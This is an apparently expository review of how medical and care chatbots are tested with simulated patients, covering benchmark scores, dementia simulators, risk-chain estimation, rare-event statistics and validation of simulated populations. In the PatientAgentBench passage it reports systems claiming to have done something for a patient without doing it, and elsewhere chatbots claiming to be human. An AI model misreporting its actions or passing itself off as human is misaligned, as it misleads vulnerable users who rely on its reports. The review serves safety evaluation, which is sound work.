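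Five models each took part in 420 conversations, covering 14 hazards in ten areas of medicine. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, avoided the hazard 69% of the time, and the worst, Llama-3-8B, 20%. The models did worst in emergencies. They responded correctly in 18% of conversations when the emergency was related to the subject of the call and in 33% when it was unrelated. A chatbot that can give the right advice about an emergency may still continue with its checklist when a patient mentions one halfway through an answer.

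These scores need a correction. In a trial on 240 transcripts, the judge caught 99.9% of the hazardous conversations but passed only 84% of the safe ones. If its error rates stayed the same in the main test, the measured score would be

measured = 0.84 × true + 0.001 × (1 − true)

A perfect chatbot would then score 84%, and Gemini's 69% would correspond to a true rate of about 82%. The score on emergencies would rise only from 18% to 21%. The models' highest score was 81%, for avoiding the hazard that mattered most for Wongbandue, claiming to be human. That score would rise to about 96%, so most of the apparent failures on this hazard could be false alarms. These figures are rough, because the judge's error rate may well differ from one hazard to another. The judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that scored best, and it may have been lenient with its own replies.

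*When Patients Cut In* (2026) extends this kind of judging to patients who interrupt. One hazard the judge checks for is the chatbot asking about several symptoms at once and the patient answering about only one. Someone with poor attention could easily do that, and the chatbot might then record the other symptoms as absent. The judge is instructed to lean towards finding a hazard when unsure. This is sensible for screening, where a clinician can dismiss a false alarm, but it inflates the measured failure rate.

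Newer chatbots do much better, at least on other tests. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which also uses simulated patients, the strongest systems passed 97% to 99% of conversations on clinical safety, while the weakest passed 56%. Some systems left out crisis services that a patient needed, invented details about a pharmacy, or claimed to have done something for the patient without using the software required to do it. A list of medical questions would not reveal the last failure, because it gives the chatbot no tasks to carry out. That failure is especially worrying for users with poor memory, who may not notice that a promised prescription never arrived.

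### Changes in a simulated patient's mood

The tests described so far look for hazards in what the chatbot writes. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure harm to the user. GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, three of each. They talked to four popular characters, including a demon and a manipulative chief executive called Alex Volkov, on Character.AI, a platform for role-play chatbots. Each patient had eight conversations with each character in each of two styles, Meow and Roar. Before and after every conversation, the simulated patient filled in a standard questionnaire about its symptoms.

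| Condition | Conversations after which the score was worse (Meow) | Conversations after which the score was worse (Roar) |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34% | 45% |
| Delusions | 92% | 95% |
| Psychosis | 48% | 40% |

These figures look alarming partly because they count any increase in score, even a single point. Many conversations would end with a worse score even if the scores moved up and down at random. There was no comparison with conversations about something harmless, such as gardening, using the same questionnaires before and after, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the characters and how much from asking the simulated patient the same questions twice. The conversations are also not typical chats, because another program steered them towards sensitive subjects to find weaknesses.

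Another problem with the depression questionnaire is that it asks about symptoms over the past two weeks, and a ten-round conversation cannot change past symptoms. A real patient's score might still move a little, because a bad mood can affect how they remember those weeks. The simulated patient answers with the conversation in its prompt, which may just lead it to give gloomier answers.

Qiu and colleagues also counted increases of at least five points out of 27, which clinicians regard as meaningful. With Alex Volkov, these occurred in 7 of 24 conversations (29.2%) in the Roar style and in none in the Meow style. This result is more useful because the patients and the character were the same and only the style changed. But the measure seems unstable. A second experiment tested a program that monitors the conversation and advises the character. The same character and style produced such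 increases in only 9.4% of conversations before the researchers switched the program on, and in none afterwards. That fall is encouraging, but the unexplained difference between the two experiments' starting rates is about twice as large.

Even with better controls, a simulated patient's change of mood would be weaker evidence than a wrong answer from a chatbot. If a chatbot tells a simulated woman to double her dose, the words come from the product that real people will use. A pharmacist can read them and say whether they are wrong, and they stay wrong if it turns out that the simulated woman was unrealistic. (The tester still needs to know how often real people would ask the question that led to the answer.)

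The simulated user's change of mood comes from a second language model, GPT-4o. When GPT-4o gives a worse score after the chat, it is in effect predicting how a depressed person would feel. Another model might predict something different from the same conversation, even though the chatbot had not changed. For the score to count as evidence of harm, GPT-4o would have to predict accurately how depressed people react to such conversations, and someone would have to check its predictions against real people.

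*A Risk Ontology for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Virtual Agents* (2025) proposes a similar comparison. Its simulated patient has explicit inner variables, such as a level of hopelessness, which the tester compares before and after a session. This makes it easier to see which part of the patient changed, but the program still determines how much hopelessness a harsh remark adds.

Mood scores are still useful for deciding which conversations to read. Alex Volkov's high rate led the researchers to dismissive replies that most readers would recognise as unkind to a depressed person, and those replies are better evidence than the score. Chatbot replies are also better evidence than simulated reactions when the concern is false beliefs in people with cognitive impairment. A transcript can prove that a chatbot told a confused simulated man it was a real woman, but if he then packs a suitcase,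 that is only a prediction about what a real man would do.

### Users who forget or are confused

*PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave developers a set of simulated patients for testing chatbots that act as doctors. The patients are based on 170 real hospital records and can vary in personality, command of the language, recall of their medical history, and confusion. This seems close to what developers would need to test chatbots on simulated people with dementia, and several later projects have borrowed the design.

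The simulated confusion, however, is that of someone who has suddenly fallen very ill, and the patient is supposed to become clearer as the conversation goes on. A person with dementia may become more confused. The simulator has 36 combinations of personality, language and recall for patients who are not confused, but only one confused patient, whose recall is good. Kyung and colleagues did this to keep the traits separate, which makes sense for checking whether raters can recognise each one, but it leaves out patients who have forgotten their history and do not know where they are.

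The study also tested the simulator itself. Four clinicians talked to the simulated patients and gave them an average of 3.89 out of 4 for realism and related qualities. Language models differed most in how well they portrayed confusion, with an automatic rater giving eight models scores from 2.5 to 4 out of 4.

Later projects have filled some gaps in how patients are simulated. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports that earlier simulated patients often described their symptoms precisely enough for a diagnosis. It made the descriptions vaguer, and clinicians found the result more realistic. A chatbot tested on the original patients would therefore have had an easier job than in a real clinic. *MoBayes* (2026) tested diagnostic systems on a "Dazed" patient with both poor recall and moderate confusion, the combination that PatientSim leaves out. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) has three levels of disorientation,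 and its disoriented patients may leave out an important part of their history unless the chatbot asks. It found that the quality of care fell as the chatbots' options grew from only diagnosing and treating to also questioning, examining, testing and referring.

In *DischargeBench* (2026), chatbots explain a treatment plan to simulated patients who are leaving hospital. The patients are set to have poor, partial or accurate recall, which controls how well they can report their past illnesses, operations and medicines. Poor recall of this kind makes it harder for a doctor to take a history, but Alzheimer's disease usually affects new memories first. A patient may describe an operation from 1985 in detail and forget the instructions about tonight's tablets within minutes. A test of discharge advice for people with dementia would have to simulate this loss of new memories and then check what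 the patient does at home.

Telling a language model to be forgetful can also make it invent things. *VeriSim* (2026) points out that a PatientSim patient with memory loss might make up a sequence of events that contradicts its own medical record, much as the distracted patients in the antidepressant test added medicines they did not take. *VeriSim* also objects that PatientSim's records come mainly from intensive care, where many patients cannot speak. This objection is less convincing because PatientSim's patients are based on emergency department visits and the complaints recorded on arrival.

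*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) lists 21 risks that arise from how patients communicate or use the system, ranging from unintentional gaps to deliberate fabrication. Clinicians helped to draw up the list. The difference between a gap and a lie matters because each needs a different response. For example, two patients may both say that they have had no tablets today, one because she has forgotten and the other because she wants more. A chatbot would be wrong to rely on either statement, but the first patient needs help to check her tablet box, and an accusing tone could frighten her.

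Researchers who simulate dementia, including the Song and Gangaraju teams, have so far not used their simulators to look for harm from chatbots. Song and colleagues say that PatientSim and similar simulators largely assume a patient whose mind is stable, and that they show too little repetition, contradictory recall and confusion about time. Their own model produces these behaviours. *LETGAMES* (2026) comes closest to testing a product, since language models told to act cognitively impaired play its memory and thinking games. These models scored lower than simulated healthy players, which shows that the instructions had an effect but not whether the games could upset or mislead anyone.

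Existing methods would already support a simple test. Suppose a simulated woman tells a medical chatbot that she has taken her blood-pressure tablet. Ten minutes later she has forgotten both the tablet and the conversation, and asks whether it is time to take it. In Lim and colleagues' terms, the expected behaviour is to remind her that she said she had taken it and suggest that she check the tablet box. The hazard is that the chatbot says yes. The tester can then run the same conversation with her memory intact and count how often the chatbot gets it wrong in each case.

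## From failures in a simulation to the probability of real harm

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells the simulated woman to take her tablet again in 3 conversations out of 100. The tester still doesn't know how many real people would take a second tablet, or how many of those would be hurt. Makers of medical devices face the same problem, and the international standard ISO 14971 sets out how they should deal with it.

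### From a hazard to an injury

*A Farewell to Harms* (Gorczyca, Arndt and colleagues, 2024) explains the standard's model, in which a hazard leads through a sequence of events to a hazardous situation, where the hazard reaches a person, and this results in harm. In its example, an insulin pump should vibrate to warn of a problem, but the vibration mechanism fails. The patient does not realise that anything is wrong, receives too little insulin and loses consciousness. As a precaution, the pump also flashes, and it sounds an alarm unless the patient presses a button to acknowledge the earlier signals. This might not protect a patient with dementia, who could press the button without understanding what it was for.

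Risk, in the standard's definition as quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), combines the probability of harm with its severity. Manufacturers often split the probability in two:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P2 is the probability that it then causes harm. Gorczyca and colleagues point out that the "probabilities" in manufacturers' files are often only ratings on a company's own scale.

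A simulation supplies some of these numbers and has to borrow others.

| Step | In the tablet example | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot says to take the tablet again | The chatbot's real replies, although the simulated user writes the questions |
| Sequence of events | She does not notice the mistake and takes the tablet | The rules or language model behind the simulated user |
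| Hazardous situation | She has taken twice her dose | The two steps above |
| Harm | Her blood pressure drops and she falls | Medical evidence from outside the simulation |
| Severity | She has a bruise or a broken hip | Medical evidence from outside the simulation |

The program counts the sequence of events as well as the hazard, but that count depends on the modeller's assumptions about the user, as does a simulated change of mood.

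The standard also fits some assistants better than others. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranked chatbots first on its 2026 list of health technology hazards, but one of its officers noted that this hazard "isn't even a medical device" (Betsy Lehman Center, *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*). Device makers start from the intended use and add reasonably foreseeable misuse. Onitiu (2025) warns in *Walking backward to ensure risk management of large language models in medicine* that reasoning forward from the intended use may leave the analysis incomplete. For users with cognitive impairment, it makes sense to also work backwards from an injury, such as a double dose, to the ways it could happen.

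Correct answers can also lead to harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, counts harm from correct behaviour separately from harm caused by failures. If 99% of answers about doses are right and the user misapplies 1% of those, then 0.99% of questions lead to a wrong dose despite a correct answer. A test that checks only for wrong answers would miss all of these cases.

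### An attempt to estimate the whole chain

Shawon and colleagues, who tested the antidepressant chatbot, left the risk analysis for any particular deployment to future work. They cite *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2025), which attempts such an analysis for a chatbot talking to a user who may be suicidal.

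Kalinich and colleagues tested whether 14 open models could recognise suicidal thoughts, requests for therapy, and conversations that had come to resemble therapy. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test texts, and psychiatrists had to check them because those about suicidal thoughts and therapy-like conversations often contained errors. From how often the models missed what they should have recognised, the researchers estimated P1 at between 2 in 100 million and 2.6 in 10,000. They put P2 at between 7 in 100,000 and about 1 in 100.

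The estimates of P1 differ by a factor of 13,000, so the choice of model could matter a great deal. Larger models generally did better, with notable exceptions.

P2 is harder to accept, because whether a missed message leads to harm depends on the person's state of mind, who is with them and what they do next. Invented texts contain no evidence about these things, so the estimate must rest on further assumptions. Kalinich and colleagues present their method as a way to bound the uncertainty and find where real-world evidence is needed, which is a better use for it than predicting how many injuries will occur.

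An ordinary test set is too small to measure a rate of 2 in 100 million, so an estimate that low probably comes from multiplying larger rates. If two safeguards each miss one message in 10,000, both will miss the same message once in 100 million if their failures are independent, but once in 10,000 if they always miss the same messages. Srivastava recommends using the full range of possibilities unless someone has shown that the failures are independent.

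### A wrong dose and a question every day

Small differences in the user can change the result a great deal. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong dose in 1% of its answers. Simulated users fail to notice 10% of these errors, while real users fail to notice 70%. (The figures are invented, but simulated users do tend to be more capable than the people they stand for.) An error then goes unnoticed after 0.1% of questions in the simulation and 0.7% in real life. With one question a day, the chance of at least one unnoticed error in a year is

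1 − (1 − 0.001)^365 = 31% for simulated users

1 − (1 − 0.007)^365 = 92% for real users

The test measured the assistant's error rate correctly, and the whole difference comes from the users.

An unnoticed error may not cause an injury. If everyone who misses an error takes the wrong dose, and one wrong dose in 200 causes an injury, 100 real users would suffer about 1.3 injuries a year, compared with about 0.2 predicted from the simulation.

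The yearly figures assume that each day's outcome is independent of the others, which may be wrong. If the assistant misreads a woman's spelling of her medicine, it may do so every time she asks. Fewer people would then receive a wrong dose, but some would receive several in a row, which could be more dangerous with a drug that builds up in the body. Lasting differences between users have a similar effect. If 70% of people miss every error and the rest miss none, the share with at least one unnoticed error in a year is 68% instead of 92%.

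Multiplying 1% by 70% also assumes that people are as likely to notice the assistant's mistakes as they were to notice mistakes when the tester measured their ability. But the lapse that leads someone to ask a question may also keep them from noticing a wrong answer. A woman who remembers that she takes one tablet every morning would notice if the assistant said two, but she has little reason to ask. She is more likely to ask when she has forgotten the dose, and then she has nothing to compare the answer with.

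Suppose she is clear-headed 80% of the time, when she misses 10% of errors, and confused the other 20%, when she misses 90%. A tester who plants errors at random times will find that she misses 26%. But if she asks nine in ten of her questions while confused, she will miss 82%, and her chance of at least one unnoticed error in a year will be 95% instead of 61%. The assistant may also make more mistakes when the question is garbled. It is unclear how strongly lapses and missed errors are correlated in real people.

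A simulation can include this link if the program keeps one record of what the woman remembers and uses it to decide both when she asks and whether an answer surprises her. A simulated user with a fixed 10% chance of missing an error cannot reproduce the link.

Comparisons between two versions of an assistant are less sensitive to these unknowns. If an update halves the rate of wrong doses, it also halves the rate of wrong doses that go unnoticed, whether users miss 10% or 70% of them. This doesn't hold if the update also changes how easily users spot mistakes, for example by making the assistant sound more confident.

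### No harm in 3,000 runs

A serious harm may be so rare that the simulation never produces it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on an event's probability is about 0.1% after 3,000 runs without the event. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators use the same rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a drug side effect that never appeared in trials. The limit is high when there are few trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50.

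Seeing no events in 3,000 runs doesn't show that an assistant is safe, because the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.1% per run. In the example, simulated users missed wrong doses at that rate, which gave a 31% chance of at least one missed wrong dose over a year. To bring the upper limit on the chance of an event in a year of daily questions down to 1%, a tester would need about 109,000 runs without an event.

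The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 runs had a severely impaired user, the upper limit for such users is 1%.

The runs must also be independent. A tester might run each of 30 simulated people 100 times and see no harm. If the harm depends on a lasting trait, such as being unable to hear a warning, the tester has checked only 30 people for it, and up to about 10% of the simulated population could still have the trait. *Physical AI* raises the same problem for robots tested with the same equipment or operators. Thousands of simulated users voiced by one language model may likewise share its tendencies.

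Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. After 520 trials without a harmful output, the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall to about a fourteenth of their previous value. The odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only about a quarter, because 520 trials would often produce no harm at either rate. A clean result is therefore good evidence that a harm is not common, but it does little to rule out a rare one.

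Kaur adds that the test inputs must resemble those the system will receive in use. The upper limit of 0.1% therefore applies only to the simulated population. In the wrong-dose example, the real rate of unnoticed errors was seven times the simulated rate, and running the same simulation a million times would not have revealed the difference.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

Most simulated conversations are uneventful, so a tester can learn more by running the dangerous ones more often than they would otherwise occur. The tester then needs to reweight the results to restore the original proportions.

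Suppose the simulated user has forgotten taking her tablet, and asks about it again, in 1% of conversations. In 1,000 ordinary runs this would happen about ten times. The tester instead runs 500 conversations in which it happens and 500 in which it does not. The assistant gives a dangerous answer in 25 of the first 500 (5%) and in one of the others (0.2%). The raw rate is 26 in 1,000, or 2.6%, which is far too high for everyday use. The reweighted rate is

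0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.2% = 0.25%

The oversampling gives a much better estimate of how the assistant handles a forgotten tablet. But the single failure in an ordinary conversation accounts for four-fifths of the overall rate, so the tester needs more ordinary runs before relying on that figure.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply the same idea, called importance sampling, to a chatbot's answers. They use steering vectors to make harmful answers more likely, and then estimate the original model's rate as

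rate = (1/k) Σ (p_i / q_i) h_i

Here k is the number of answers, p_i is the probability that the original model would give answer i, q_i is the probability that the altered model would give it, and h_i is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

Their results also show that testing one answer per question can miss harmful answers. The most likely answer from one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, was harmful for 1.6% of 313 test questions. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Innocent rewording of a question could also change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a rate measured on a simulated user's phrasing may not hold for a real person's.

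Importance sampling works only if the altered test can still produce every kind of case that the original could. A tester who simulated only cases of forgotten tablets would have no evidence about ordinary conversations, and reweighting the results could not make up for that. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which searches automatically for the inputs most likely to cause errors, therefore mixes in ordinary cases, which also stops any single result from getting an enormous weight.

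Sometimes the tester does not know in advance which situations are dangerous. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) starts from ordinary outputs and shifts effort towards unfinished ones that seem to be heading for the rare event. A tester could do something similar with conversations. When a simulated user starts to doubt whether she has taken her tablet, the program could make ten copies of the conversation, continue each separately, and count each as a tenth of a run.

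Published test sets often concentrate on dangerous situations without adjusting for how rare they are in everyday use, so their failure rates can be much higher than those in everyday use. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of them work. The study counted direct answers to 30 questions about suicide as failures, and Ash gave them 11.27% of the time. In 20,000 real conversations, clinicians found three mentions of self-harm (0.015%) where the user received no crisis information, and no missed suicide risk.

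The proportion of risky messages explains only part of this gap. Almost all of Ash's direct answers in the test were to questions that clinicians had rated as medium risk or lower. The test also left out a separate detector that protects real users. Ash may have had no chance to fail in this way in most real conversations. Among conversations that a language model had flagged as possibly risky, the failure rate was 0.38%, which Stamatis and colleagues call a lower bound.

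Reweighting a chatbot's answers is comparatively easy because the model outputs the probability of every word. But how often people forget a tablet and ask again has to be measured by observing real people. If this happens in 5% of conversations instead of 1%, the rate of dangerous answers estimated from the same 1,000 runs rises from 0.25% to 0.44%.

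## Checking whether a simulated population is credible

Suppose researchers find that, on 5% of days, real people ask about a tablet they have already taken (the figures here are invented). A tester can easily make simulated users ask equally often in more than one way. The users might forget having taken the tablet on half of all days and ask on a tenth of those, or they might forget on 5% of days and ask every time. The assistant receives the same number of questions either way, but in the first case users also forget without asking on 45% of days, and some will take a second tablet without telling the assistant.

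### Five kinds of check

Matching a real figure is called calibration, and it is only one of the checks that a simulated population needs.

| Check | What the tester does | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirms that the code follows the intended rules | The tested parts of the program work as planned | That the rules are right |
| Calibration | Adjusts the model until its output matches chosen real data | The model can reproduce those data | That it does so for the right reasons |
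| Validation | Compares the model with real data that nobody used to build it | The model predicts that outcome in similar people and conditions | That it predicts other outcomes or works for other people |
| Sensitivity analysis | Changes inputs or rules and runs the model again | How much those inputs or rules affect the result | Which values are correct, or what the model leaves out |
| Monte Carlo precision | Calculates how much the average result would vary with new random draws | Whether there are enough runs | Whether the average is close to the truth |

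A program can pass verification and still be badly wrong. SimDem's first safety score would have passed because the code correctly calculated its formula, even though the formula counted a nurse's presence as a danger.

Calibration can't distinguish the two kinds of forgetful user, since the tester adjusted both to ask on 5% of days. Validation could distinguish them if researchers counted the tablets left at the end of the month, because people who often take a second tablet will run out early. The count is a fair test only if nobody used it to build the model. If the tester changes the rate of forgetting to match it, the count becomes calibration data, and validation needs new data.

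In *Validation of a model-based virtual trials method for tight glycemic control*, Chase, Suhaimi and colleagues (2010) tested simulations of intensive-care patients being treated to control their blood sugar. They used matched groups of patients from a clinical trial to check that the predictions did not depend on which patients' data were used to build the simulations. Researchers could similarly test simulated users of an assistant by building them from data on people who heard one style of prompt, then predicting how a matched group responded to another style.

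### Ranking two designs or predicting injuries

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) uses a standard called operational validity, under which a model's output only has to be accurate enough for its intended purpose in the situations it is meant to cover.

Choosing between two designs usually requires less accuracy than predicting an injury rate, because some unknowns, such as the chance that a second tablet leads to a fall, affect both designs equally. Other unknowns can reverse the ranking. Suppose that anyone who forgets having taken a tablet will take another unless something stops them. Assistant A answers correctly whenever someone asks whether they have taken it. Assistant B shows a message on the tablet box, which half of the people who forget will notice. Assistant A then prevents more second tablets than B only if more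 than half of the people who forget ask.

The better design depends on how often people forget and how often they then ask. If they forget on half of all days and rarely ask, A prevents a second tablet on 5% of days and B on 25%. If they forget on 5% of days and always ask, A still prevents one on 5% of days, but B on only 2.5%. Both simulated populations match the observed number of questions, but B does better in the first and A in the second.

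### A model of dementia care in China

In *Evidence-based construction and validation of an agent-based model of community integrated care*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) simulate dementia care in Chinese communities. Their model contains no AI assistant, but they report each kind of check separately, so readers can see what each one contributes.

The model has 1,000 care units, each with a person with dementia and a family carer. Every simulated month, the program updates the person's illness, then calculates whether the carer seeks help, using a formula that combines factors such as need, trust, money and exhaustion. It then applies the responses of doctors and care services. The researchers ran the model 100 times, each for 60 simulated months.

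Verification included checking whether behavioural symptoms were more common at more severe stages of dementia, as intended, and whether families stopped asking for community services once the person had moved into an institution.

Zhu and colleagues calibrated one feature of the starting population, the share of people with behavioural and psychological symptoms such as agitation or delusions. This share was 75.7% in a Chinese meta-analysis. They shifted the starting probabilities for all stages of dementia together, which kept the differences between the stages, until 75.6% of the simulated people had symptoms.

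The match did not last, as the share rose to 80.1% after one month, 94.6% after twelve and 96.4% after sixty. Zhu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 96.3% to 96.5% for the final figure.

### Why the narrow interval is not reassuring

The final share varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 100 runs, the margin on the average is

1.96 × 0.6 / √100 = 0.12 percentage points

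With 10,000 runs, the margin would shrink to 0.012 points. Like the margin in Evenden and colleagues' results, it measures only the precision of the average, so it would be just as narrow if the rules were wrong.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the population's makeup, because all 100 runs start with the same 1,000 care units. The starting mix of severity comes from a study of 276 people in Taiwan, of whom 9% had severe dementia. Even if those people were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 6% to 12%.

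Zhu and colleagues tested one uncertain input, the monthly rate at which people without symptoms develop them. They had set it at 0.18 and describe it as specific to the model rather than an observed rate. When they varied it from 0.14 to 0.22, the final share ranged from 95.5% to 96.9%. So even a modest change to one input can move the result outside the interval of 96.3% to 96.5%.

The range is still small, which could suggest that the result is robust. A two-state calculation, like the one for disoriented nursing-home residents, shows why it is not. If a fraction e of people without symptoms develop them each month and a fraction r of those with symptoms lose them, the share with symptoms settles at

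share = e / (e + r)

A recovery rate of 0.67% a month reproduces the final figure of 96.4%. With that rate, this two-state version stays within one percentage point of the published results at 1, 12, 24 and 60 months, although it leaves out the stages of dementia.

| Monthly rate of new symptoms (e) | Monthly rate of recovery (r) | Long-run share with symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.67% | 95.4% |
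| 18% | 0.67% | 96.4% |
| 22% | 0.67% | 97.0% |
| 18% | 3% | 85.7% |
| 18% | 5.8% | 75.6% |

Changing the rate of new symptoms has little effect on the share of people with symptoms, because at any of these rates nearly everyone soon has them and few people lose them. Varying only that rate would therefore miss the much larger effect of the recovery rate. If about 6% of people with symptoms lost them each month, the share would have stayed at its starting level.

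The rule itself may also be wrong. At a rate of 0.18 a month, a person without symptoms develops them after about five and a half months on average, but people live with dementia for years (7.7 on average in the English simulation by Evenden and colleagues). If symptoms really appeared so quickly and rarely went away, the share of people with dementia who have them should be well above the survey figure of 76%. The survey figure may be too low, but it seems at least as likely that symptoms appear more slowly, or come and go more, than in the model.

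### A population in which nobody dies

The simulated people have an average age of 76.6 at the start, and all 1,000 are still alive five years later. Zhu and colleagues left out death because people with dementia die of many causes, including falls and infections, that differ from the processes they wanted to model. If 10% died each year (an invented rate), about 590 would remain after five years. People with severe dementia would probably die sooner, so leaving out death is likely to inflate both the share of severe cases (which rises from 9% to 56%) and the number of hospital admissions (2,374).

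To measure the effect of leaving death out of the model, a tester would have to add it and compare the results. The omission would be even more serious in a safety test of an assistant, because such a test should count events like fatal falls.

Zhu and colleagues call their model a reference scenario and do not present its results as a forecast. Later experiments will add changes such as care coordinators and compare the results with this baseline. This is a reasonable aim, and some errors will cancel out in the comparison, but others may not. In the model, a person can enter an institution only after the carer has been under heavy strain for six months and there is a trigger, either a hospital stay or behavioural symptoms. When nearly everyone has symptoms, the trigger is almost always present, and admission depends mostly on the carer's strain and on money. A service that prevented symptoms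 in real life might therefore seem, in the model, to do little to keep people at home.

They acknowledge that the model still needs checking against data that follow real people over time. So far, they have shown that the program is well documented, that its starting population matches a chosen survey figure, and that 100 runs are enough.

### Fixed rules and language models

Zhu and colleagues chose fixed rules over a language model for their simulation. A specialist can trace each simulated decision to a study, an expert's judgement or a stated assumption, and anyone with the same code, settings and random numbers will get the same output. They also point out that researchers disagree about whether language models reproduce the variety of human behaviour. They say fixed rules suit their purpose, but do not claim that such rules are always better.

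A traceable rule can still be wrong, as the rate of new symptoms shows, but a critic can find the doubtful number and change it. If a user simulated by a language model agrees to take a second tablet, nobody can point to the number that caused it.

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which several language-model agents interact, for example on a simulated social network. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the behaviour looked plausible, made by people, as in the expert ratings of simulated patients, or by language models. Roughly half of the studies made some objective comparison with external evidence, but they often compared the wrong thing. Researchers studying how a platform's algorithm affects its users need to show that simulated users share posts, or respond to what they see, as real users do, and it helps little to show that the simulated posts read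 like human ones.

Larooij and Törnberg's review separates validation from tests of internal consistency, such as whether agents with different personalities behave differently. It counts these tests as verification, because a simulation can be perfectly consistent and still be unlike real life. By the same standard, StsPatient's graded severity shows that the severity control works, but does not show that the patients resemble people with dementia.

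Most of the studies also reported a single run, probably partly because of cost. Larooij and Törnberg give an example in which 100 agents each interact ten times per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a language model. At June 2025 prices, that cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They put the second figure at half a million dollars, but their prices give $100,000.) A conversation between one simulated user and one chatbot takes only a few dozen calls, so cost is a weaker reason for testers of assistants to run it only once.

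Language models also create a validation problem that fixed rules do not. The study that the tester wants to reproduce may be in the model's training data. If the model then produces the published result, it may be repeating the finding rather than simulating the study's participants.

### Ten studies of assistants repeated with simulated people

*Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a much more direct comparison with human evidence. The researchers repeated ten published studies of people using home and voice assistants, with GPT-4o playing both the assistant and the participants. The original studies had between 12 and 58 participants each. Some recruited older adults, but none focused on people with cognitive impairment.

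Xuan and colleagues counted a replication as successful if it led to the same main conclusions. They had GPT-4o summarise the original and simulated answers to 25 research questions, and used another model to measure how similar the summaries were in meaning. The average similarity score was 0.88, where 1 is the maximum.

That number is hard to interpret. Two summaries that answer the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even if they disagree. Knowing how a deliberately wrong answer scores would help. In one case, the original paper did not give its interview questions, so the researchers told the simulated interviewer which themes the real participants had raised, such as trust and humour. The simulated participants then talked about trust and humour, as would be expected when the interviewer had been given those themes.

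Another of the ten studies combines calibration and validation in one experiment. The original participants had rated their own personalities and that of their ideal assistant. Xuan and colleagues gave the simulated participants the same average personality as the real ones, so agreement on those self-ratings is only calibration. The ratings of the ideal assistant are a better test, and the simulation did well on them. Both real and simulated participants wanted an assistant more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable than themselves.

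The simulated participants reproduced opinions better than behaviour. Similarity averaged 0.91 for interview studies and 0.82 for studies in which people used an assistant controlled by a hidden researcher. Direct comparisons of behaviour show larger gaps. When participants set up rules for a smart home, direct commands made up 44% of what the real participants did, compared with 70% for the simulated ones. The rest of what the real participants did was editing, testing and asking questions. In another study, simulated people answered a smart speaker more often than real people did at most hours of the day.

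Xuan and colleagues suggest that the simulated people lack the moods, distractions and hesitation that make real people ignore a device. For safety, this gap matters more than the agreement on opinions, because it closely resembles the excessive compliance that raters noticed in Gangaraju and colleagues' simulated patients. A simulated user who rarely tests a rule may also miss a mistake that a real person would have caught.

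Simulated people sometimes had different opinions from real people. In one study, both groups ranked nine situations in which an assistant speaks up without being asked, from most to least invasive. Real people ranked interrupting a disagreement to settle it first, while simulated people ranked it sixth. A designer who relied on the simulation could have built a feature that many people would find offensive.

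### A simulator that a regulator accepted

The best-known simulated patients to gain official acceptance are those for type 1 diabetes. People with this disease need to take insulin, but too much can cause dangerously low blood sugar. An "artificial pancreas" links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through software that sets the dose.

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a replacement for animal trials of this software. *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes its 300 simulated patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Equations model how glucose and insulin move through the body, and each patient has a different set of values for 26 parameters. The simulator also reproduces the errors of particular glucose sensors and the delays of particular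 pumps.

The researchers checked whether the effect of a dose of insulin varied as much between simulated patients as between real ones, whether glucose levels in simulated children followed the patterns seen in clinical trials, and whether the simulator reproduced moderate episodes of low blood sugar induced in adults. In April 2008, the FDA allowed a clinical trial of an artificial pancreas on the basis of simulation alone.

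The FDA had let simulation replace animal testing, but not human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues write that good results in simulation do not guarantee good results in patients, and that simulation is "not a substitute for" clinical trials. It can rule out poor designs and test extreme situations before anyone wears the device.

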